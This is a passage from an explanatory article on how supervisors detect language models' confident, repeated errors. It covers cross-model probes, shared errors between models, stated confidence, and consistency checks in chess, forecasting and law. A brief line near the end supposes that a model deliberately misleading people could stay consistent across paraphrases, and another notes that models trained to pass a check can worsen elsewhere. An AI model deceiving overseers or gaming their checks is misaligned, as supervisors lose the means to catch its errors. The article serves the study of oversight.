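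On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, format agreement and resampling both had an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B. On TableBench, a harder set, format agreement did worse than resampling for all three models that Voss tested both ways (0.78 against 0.85 for Llama, 0.79 against 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.78 against 0.83 for GPT-4o mini).

Combining the two signals raised Llama's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82, which suggests that each detects some errors that the other misses. Some of the gain may come from comparing more answers, since the combination uses nine per question instead of four or five.

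When all four formats produced the same answer, it was right more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 40 per cent when fewer than three agreed. Up to 15 per cent of the unanimous answers were therefore wrong.

### Reading a second model's internal states

Another model can expose a stable error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B shared only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors, though on some of the rest it may have given inconsistent answers or made a different mistake.

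Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, and estimates whether an answer is wrong. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked. Tan and colleagues trained one probe on the model that gave the answer. They then fed the question and answer into a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on its hidden states. The final error score is a weighted average:

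score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × verifier's probe.

They chose the weight λ by testing values between 0 and 1 on a separate set of marked answers.

The table compares the signals, averaged over four answering models and two sets of questions. The researchers trained the probes on one set and tested them on the other. P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

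| Signal | AUROC on stable errors | AUROC on unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the answering model | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The cross-model probe performed best on stable errors in all eight tests. The ordinary probe also did much better than semantic entropy, so a model's hidden states contain some information about its stable errors that its repeated answers do not.

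The verifier was larger than the answering model in all of these tests, so it may have helped because it was more capable, not just because it was a different model. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. The two verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC to 0.836 and 0.845, while those with 70 and 72 billion raised it to 0.879 and 0.869. For the 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the answering model's own probe. Most of the benefit therefore came from the verifier's greater ability. Someone supervising the most capable model available has no larger verifier to use and could expect gains closer to those from the 3-billion-parameter verifiers.

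A supervisor without an answer key can use a second model to measure how unlikely the first model's answer is. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the question and answer to the second model and calculate the answer's perplexity. For a one-token answer, this is 1 divided by the probability the second model assigns to that token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 1.1 and a probability of 0.02 gives 50. On MMLU, this signal had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

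Gorbett and Jana's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the results varied with the task. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with supporting text, Qwen's perplexity separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. Gorbett and Jana aim the method at confident errors, but these AUROCs are averages over all errors.

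### How often different models share a mistake

Evidence from more recent models is less encouraging than Tan's 9.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items, each a finance question combined with one type of variation. Both models were stably wrong on the same 159 items, 3.54 times the 45 that Zhang and colleagues calculated would occur if the models' errors were independent.

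The baseline of 45 implies that each model failed about 10 per cent of items. That is closer to the models' overall error rate in this study than to their stable-error rate of about 5 per cent, so the true excess may be larger. Either way, roughly a third or more of one model's stable errors were also stable errors for the other. Tan's figure is lower partly because it counts only identical wrong answers to open-ended questions, whereas two models can fail the same finance item in different ways.

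Ding checked whether models choose the same wrong option. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and picked the same wrong option on ten, or 71 per cent. Their preferences for certain letters would produce a match only 38 per cent of the time. The match rate was 67 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, though the Opus result could be chance because there were only 12 shared errors. Both companies' models repeated these shared wrong answers in most of their samples, so resampling either model would not have raised much suspicion.

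In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question selected the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote among them chose it on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

### The limit of a unanimous panel

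In *LLMs as a Jury*, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered every problem once, without seeing the others' work. Liu (2026) measured how often all four gave the same wrong answer. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor, because no method based on the models' agreement can find those errors.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the panel's majority | Accuracy when unanimous | Shared-error floor |
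|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can be almost any number, so they rarely match. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, each question has up to ten options, and the models can all choose the same wrong one. On GPQA, some shared mistakes came from conventions that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks usually use.

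Liu derives a formula for the floor. Let M be the number of models, a their average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, s the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer, and k = 1/ρ − 1. Then

floor = s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j).

The product is the chance that all the models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. For four models with 90 per cent accuracy, a correlation of 0.5 and an s of 0.7, the floor is 0.7 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would be about 0.002 per cent, so correlation makes unanimous errors roughly 300 times as common in this example.

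Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation, but not by much. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families.

The floors are uncertain. Ding measured 63 per cent accuracy on GPQA questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, well above the 37 per cent for Liu's panel, which includes that model. Liu's set-up may therefore have cut answers short or misread them. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, too few to show that shared errors never happen there.

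### Whether shared errors grow with ability

Two large studies found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a similarity score that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on 65.3 per cent of them, mostly because both would be right. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, their similarity is 0.28. Goel and colleagues grouped models of similar accuracy, compared only those from different developers, and found higher similarity in the more accurate groups. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

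*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to MMLU questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies.

Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend, for the same reason that they can make stable errors seem to grow with ability.

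The newest evidence comes from judging, not from answering questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open models. A common approximation for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

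n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 1.4 for the three leading models.

Errors by leading models and by the small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, but a weak model's own errors make it less useful for checking a strong one than this low correlation suggests. The table shows estimated results when a supervisor checks a judge with 92 per cent accuracy against another judge and flags every disagreement. The estimates use the correlations that Hossain and colleagues report and accuracies of 92 per cent for a second leading model and 66 per cent for a small open one.

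| Second judge | Errors flagged | Right decisions flagged | Flags that are errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 40% | 4% | 50% | 0.68 |
| Small open model | 55% | 33% | 13% | 0.61 |

The small model catches more errors, but it raises so many false alarms that the second leading model is the better check. The second leading model still misses 60 per cent of the errors because it makes the same ones.

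The cause of the correlation is unknown. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among instruction-tuned models, which might mean that post-training is a cause. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with reinforcement learning, the correlation fell slightly. Wrong reference labels may also inflate the correlation for the leading models.

Choosing a second model whose writing differs from the first's could help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by compressing their responses together, since texts that share patterns compress better as a pair. Pairs of models whose writing differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten other benchmarks, though the relation was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability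 and similarity of meaning). A supervisor could calculate this measure without an answer key.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A model can state its confidence along with its answer, which takes almost no extra computation and requires no second model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence* tested this on TriviaQA, where stated confidence did better than agreement with three further samples.

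| Signal | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | Claude Sonnet 5, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being right, asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

There are too few errors for the exact figures to mean much, but they do put a lower bound on how well stated confidence separated the stable errors, four from DeepSeek and two from Sonnet, from right answers. DeepSeek's nine errors and 90 right answers make 810 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.956 means that stated confidence misranked the equivalent of about 36 pairs. Even if the four stable errors account for all of that loss, their AUROC against the right answers is about 0.90. The same calculation for Sonnet's two stable errors gives at least 0.75. In these few cases, the models usually reported less confidence in the wrong answers they repeated than in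 right ones.

Other studies found much weaker results. Wu and colleagues' tests averaged between 0.49 and 0.54, because models often reported near-certainty in wrong answers. In Voss's tests on WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 99.5 per cent but was right 76 per cent of the time, and its AUROC was 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.81 on the same questions. Ding found that stated confidence tracked correctness no better than resampling did for GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, but the test had only 50 questions and wide margins of error.

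Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash are more recent than the models in the other studies, so newer models may report their confidence better. But TriviaQA is also an easier test, and the researchers accepted seven answers that automatic marking had wrongly rejected, which could otherwise have counted as confident errors. No study has tested old and new models on the same questions with equally careful marking.

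Stated confidence also depends on wording. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for a probability. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4 and 9 per cent of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A supervisor using a fixed threshold would accept a somewhat different set of answers depending on how the request is phrased.

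### The remedies compared

The evidence on stable errors is direct for only some of these signals. For the others, the table gives results over all answers.

| Signal | Access needed | Evidence on stable errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context (C3) | Answers only, about 60 per question | Indirect: beats resampling by about 0.04 in AUROC on average (Wu and colleagues) | Some wrong answers don't move |
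| Change of format | Answers only, four per question | Indirect: raises one model's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82 when combined with resampling (Voss) | Suits only tables and similar data |
| Cross-model probe | Hidden states of both models, and marked answers for training | Direct: AUROC of 0.83, against 0.75 for an ordinary probe (Tan and colleagues) | Works best with a larger verifier |
| Second model's surprise | Token probabilities from the second model | Indirect: AUROC of 0.73 on MMLU, against 0.59 for the model's own uncertainty (Gorbett and Jana) | Tested only on small models |
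| Agreement between models | Answers from several models | Direct for errors a panel shares: unanimous and wrong on 0 to 14% of questions (Liu) | Strong models share many errors |
| P(True) | Token probabilities from the answering model | Direct: AUROC of 0.66 (Tan and colleagues) | Much weaker on stable errors than on unstable ones |
| Stated confidence | One number with each answer | Direct but tiny: AUROC of at least 0.90 on four errors and 0.75 on two | Near chance for many older models, and sensitive to wording |

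## What is left for supervising models beyond human ability?

If a model gives conflicting answers to two equivalent questions, at least one answer is wrong, and a supervisor can know this without knowing the right answer. If the answers agree, both may be right or both may be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for two experts who take a test. If they disagree on any question, they cannot both have full marks, but if they agree on every question, they could both have any mark from zero upwards.

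Disagreement therefore puts an upper limit on accuracy. When a question has only one right answer, the share of wordings that a model answers correctly cannot exceed the share that produce its most common answer. In the ten-question example from the first section, the average stability score is 0.80, so at most 80 per cent of the 40 answers could be right. The scores set no lower limit, so all 40 could be wrong.

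Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build an alarm that needs no answer key. In one test, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and chose the first, the second or a tie. GPT-4 declared three ties and the panel ten. Whatever the right answers were, these totals alone prove that at least one judge was right on no more than about 46 per cent of the pairs in at least one of the three categories, though not which judge or which category. Human experts' marking showed that GPT-4 was right on only about 14 per cent of the true ties.

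### Consistency checks in chess, forecasting and law

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) introduced this way of testing highly capable models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They look for sets of questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, equivalent questions must have the same answer, and a team cannot be more likely to win a tournament than to get through its group stage.

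The main test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. The engine rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its rating changed when it should have stayed the same.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
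| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large changes were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, then cut that chance to zero once Black had played it. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many of the largest ones as random sampling did.

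The forecasting test used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Fluri and colleagues scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations. A paraphrase violation was strong if the highest and lowest probabilities for the same event differed by more than 20 percentage points.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
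| An event and its opposite have probabilities that sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Asking the identical question four times showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. GPT-4 was more consistent on every rule, but only slightly on the hardest, so demanding checks may still reveal faults after simple ones no longer do.

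In law, the researchers tested a classifier that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact in a case rarely changed the prediction. But when they reworded the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, then altered each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases (5 per cent), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

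### Does consistency track accuracy?

Forecasting allows a test of this, because events eventually show which forecasts were good. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared forecasters built on eight language models. They measured inconsistency as the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. If a model gives probabilities p and q to two wordings of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

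−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

The profit is zero when p equals q and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers used that second value as the threshold for a violation, and OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, reached that threshold on more than half of the paraphrased pairs.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

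| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paraphrase stability was a weak guide on one set of questions and a moderate one on the other. The best check compared a model's probabilities for one event, for a second event given the first, and for both together. A model that always answers 50 per cent can pass a paraphrase check but fails this one. The ten checks together predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than the models' error rates on MMLU did (correlations of 0.55 and 0.38). These correlations are across a small number of forecasters, not across the forecasts of a single model.

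Later results are mixed. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar chess checks on six language models. On four types of change, the models ranked in the same order by stability as by accuracy, except that the top two swapped places. When the researchers rotated the board, however, no model was consistent on more than 10.6 per cent of pairs, and the least accurate model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was the most consistent.

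*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on live prediction markets. One check tested whether the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes summed to 1, and all 21 models scored between 0.993 and 0.996. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest consistency score but the worst Brier score, 0.303, compared with 0.184 for the best model, a version of GPT-5. The check was probably easy to pass, because the models seem to have given all of an event's probabilities in one response.

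Making forecasts consistent does not necessarily make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks they used but not reliably more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues found much the same in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), using a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Moving its probabilities to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent. A language model without special training also removed every contradiction, but made the score 4.0 per cent worse. The best method used a model that had been trained on past outcomes and read the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the score by 9.3 per cent but left some contradictions.

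### Two models with the same stability

Without an answer key, we cannot tell whether a model's stable answers can be trusted. Suppose two models each answer 20,000 questions, and 98 per cent of each model's answers are stable. The first is wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and the stable share is 0.985 among its right answers (s1) and 0.485 among its wrong ones (s0). The second is wrong on 20 per cent, with an s1 of 0.99 and an s0 of 0.94.

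| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 19,503 | 15,840 |
| Stable and wrong | 97 | 3,760 |
| Unstable and right | 297 | 160 |
| Unstable and wrong | 103 | 240 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 0.5% | 19.2% |

A supervisor who sees only which answers are stable counts 19,600 stable and 400 unstable answers from each model, and cannot tell them apart. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, then

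share of stable answers = (1 − e) × s1 + e × s0.

Testing more questions measures the left side more precisely, but there are still three unknowns on the right.

### Measuring s0 on questions people can mark

The obvious fix is to check stable answers to questions that people can mark, and assume that the results also hold for harder ones. The checking itself is practical. If experts mark 300 randomly chosen stable answers and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99^300). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

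A sample of 300 would easily distinguish the two models above, because it would contain one or two errors from the first and about 58 from the second. Zhang and colleagues recommend marking a small sample like this before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. They also suggest that developers publish the error rate among accepted answers alongside any consistency score.

The error rate in the accepted set will rise on harder questions even if s1 and s0 stay the same, because more of the answers are wrong to begin with. A supervisor could instead carry over s1 and s0, measure the share of stable answers on the hard questions, and solve for the error rate:

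e = (s1 − share of stable answers)/(s1 − s0).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tested a correction of this kind in simulations of AI judges. The correction remained unbiased when the marked and unmarked questions differed only in their share of right answers, while several other methods did not. However, estimating s0 requires many wrong answers, so it takes more work than checking accepted answers.

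The correction also depends heavily on s0 staying the same. Suppose the first model gives stable answers to 94 per cent of a set of hard questions. With its original s1 and s0, the formula gives an error rate of 9 per cent, and 4.6 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. But if s0 is actually 0.85 on these questions, the model answers 33 per cent of them wrongly, and 30 per cent of its accepted answers are wrong.

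### Why the figures may not carry over

Stable errors can be more common on one type of question than another, even within a single field. Combining s0 from the CFA Level 1 questions used by Zhang and colleagues with the models' overall error rate on FinQA would give an estimate of stable errors in about 4.4 per cent of FinQA observations. The actual figure was 7.5 per cent.

Experiments that reuse thresholds for other confidence scores on a different dataset have had mixed results. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one test of long factual answers and applied them to another, FActScore. Error rates there stayed broadly in line with their targets, though the results were worse than on the original test. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) applied a threshold from one set of open-ended questions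 to TriviaQA, and the system accepted no answers. The paper attributes this to differences between the datasets, but the system also accepted no answers when thresholds were set on TriviaQA's own questions, so the method may have been too strict.

The choice of marked questions matters too. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) used the uncertainty in a model's word choices to estimate its accuracy on unmarked mathematics and science tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates were off by 7 percentage points on average when the marked questions came from one easy and one very hard test, and by 13 points when they came from two tests of middling difficulty. Supervisors of a model beyond human ability can't mark the hardest questions, so they would have to extrapolate from easier ones.

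Values of s1 and s0 measured on an old model may also be wrong for a new one. On MMLU-Redux at a temperature of 0.7, using Llama 3 8B's values for Llama 3.3 70B would predict that about 9 per cent of the larger model's accepted answers were wrong, but 18 per cent actually were.

Questions that nobody can mark may also depend on rarer knowledge. A model might guess differently each time about a fact it barely encountered in training, which would lower s0, or repeat the only false statement it had seen, which would raise it. Developers can also train away mistakes that people recognise, so models may come to make unusually few stable errors on marked questions. A model that deliberately misleads people could do so consistently across paraphrases.

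A supervisor may not notice when the figures stop applying. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found that methods monitoring the inputs or the model's confidence missed changes in the mix of right answers. A simple test of how often the model chose each answer detected 95 to 99 per cent of these changes, but it would not reveal a rise in s0 if the mix of answers stayed the same. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy estimates based only on a model's own outputs become less reliable as the data change.

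*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examined methods meant to get truthful answers to questions people cannot grade, including some methods that learn from easier questions. Features of the text unrelated to truth could mislead these methods, and the paper concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because they used cleaner data. It also warns that such failures could go unnoticed without an answer key.

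### Labels that arrive later

In some fields, the right answer eventually becomes known without a human expert. Yuan and colleagues scored their forecasts on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. A supervisor could check stability against outcomes in the same way, by asking for each forecast in several wordings and waiting for the event. This works less well for long-range forecasts, since the model may be obsolete before the outcomes are known. Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 consistency checks about events up to 2028 so that developers could compare forecasters in the meantime.

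Mathematics can supply exact labels. A model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but this can be much easier than finding the proof. Supervisors could use such proofs to measure stable errors on problems that no person has solved. But the sample would leave out problems for which no system found a proof, and stable errors may be most common on those.

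With either source of labels, a rate of stable errors measured in one domain may still not hold in another. A low rate in formal mathematics is weak evidence of a low rate in medical advice, where a model may have learned false claims from its training text.

### What stability can still do

Unstable answers are still worth reviewing, as long as nobody treats the stable ones as proven. Reviewing the 400 unstable answers in the example would find 103 of the first model's 200 errors, but only 240 of the second model's 4,000, because 400 answers can contain at most 400 errors. Reviewers who cannot judge the answers could still compare the reasoning behind two that conflict, or delay a decision that depends on them. The reasoning can be informative, because when Yuan and colleagues withheld it from the model that reconciled forecasts, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per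 cent.

Instability can also show where to use more computation. With eight times as much search, Leela's consistency failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An engine could reserve the extra search for positions where its ratings of equivalent boards differ. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work on another engine, Stockfish, in which these differences disappeared once Stockfish searched each position deeply enough.

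Developers can run the same checks on successive versions of a model without an answer key. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran them on Qwen3-8B before and after training it on forecasting questions with known outcomes. On questions about events up to 2028, the guaranteed profit from betting against its forecasts fell by 15 per cent overall. But it rose by 46 per cent for pairs of an event and its opposite, revealing a specific weakness years before the outcomes would be known.

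A better consistency score is weaker evidence than a worse one, particularly if the developer has trained or prompted the model to pass the check. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, strong inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but strong inconsistencies between answers to paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. Developers therefore need to keep some checks out of training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way to label training data by finding a model's most confident answer in a group of related questions and changing the other answers to fit it. Like rewarding the majority answer, this can remove the disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

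Finding definite faults requires the fewest assumptions. A single contradiction proves that a model made a mistake, whatever the values of s1 and s0, as long as the questions really are equivalent. People can often confirm that equivalence even when they can't do the task themselves. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) added moves to Go positions that a human player could recognise as meaningless, and found cases where these moves caused the programs to make mistakes. Some faults are even easier to confirm. In 818 of their responses to rotated chess positions, the language models tested by Hu and colleagues rejected the position on the grounds that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.
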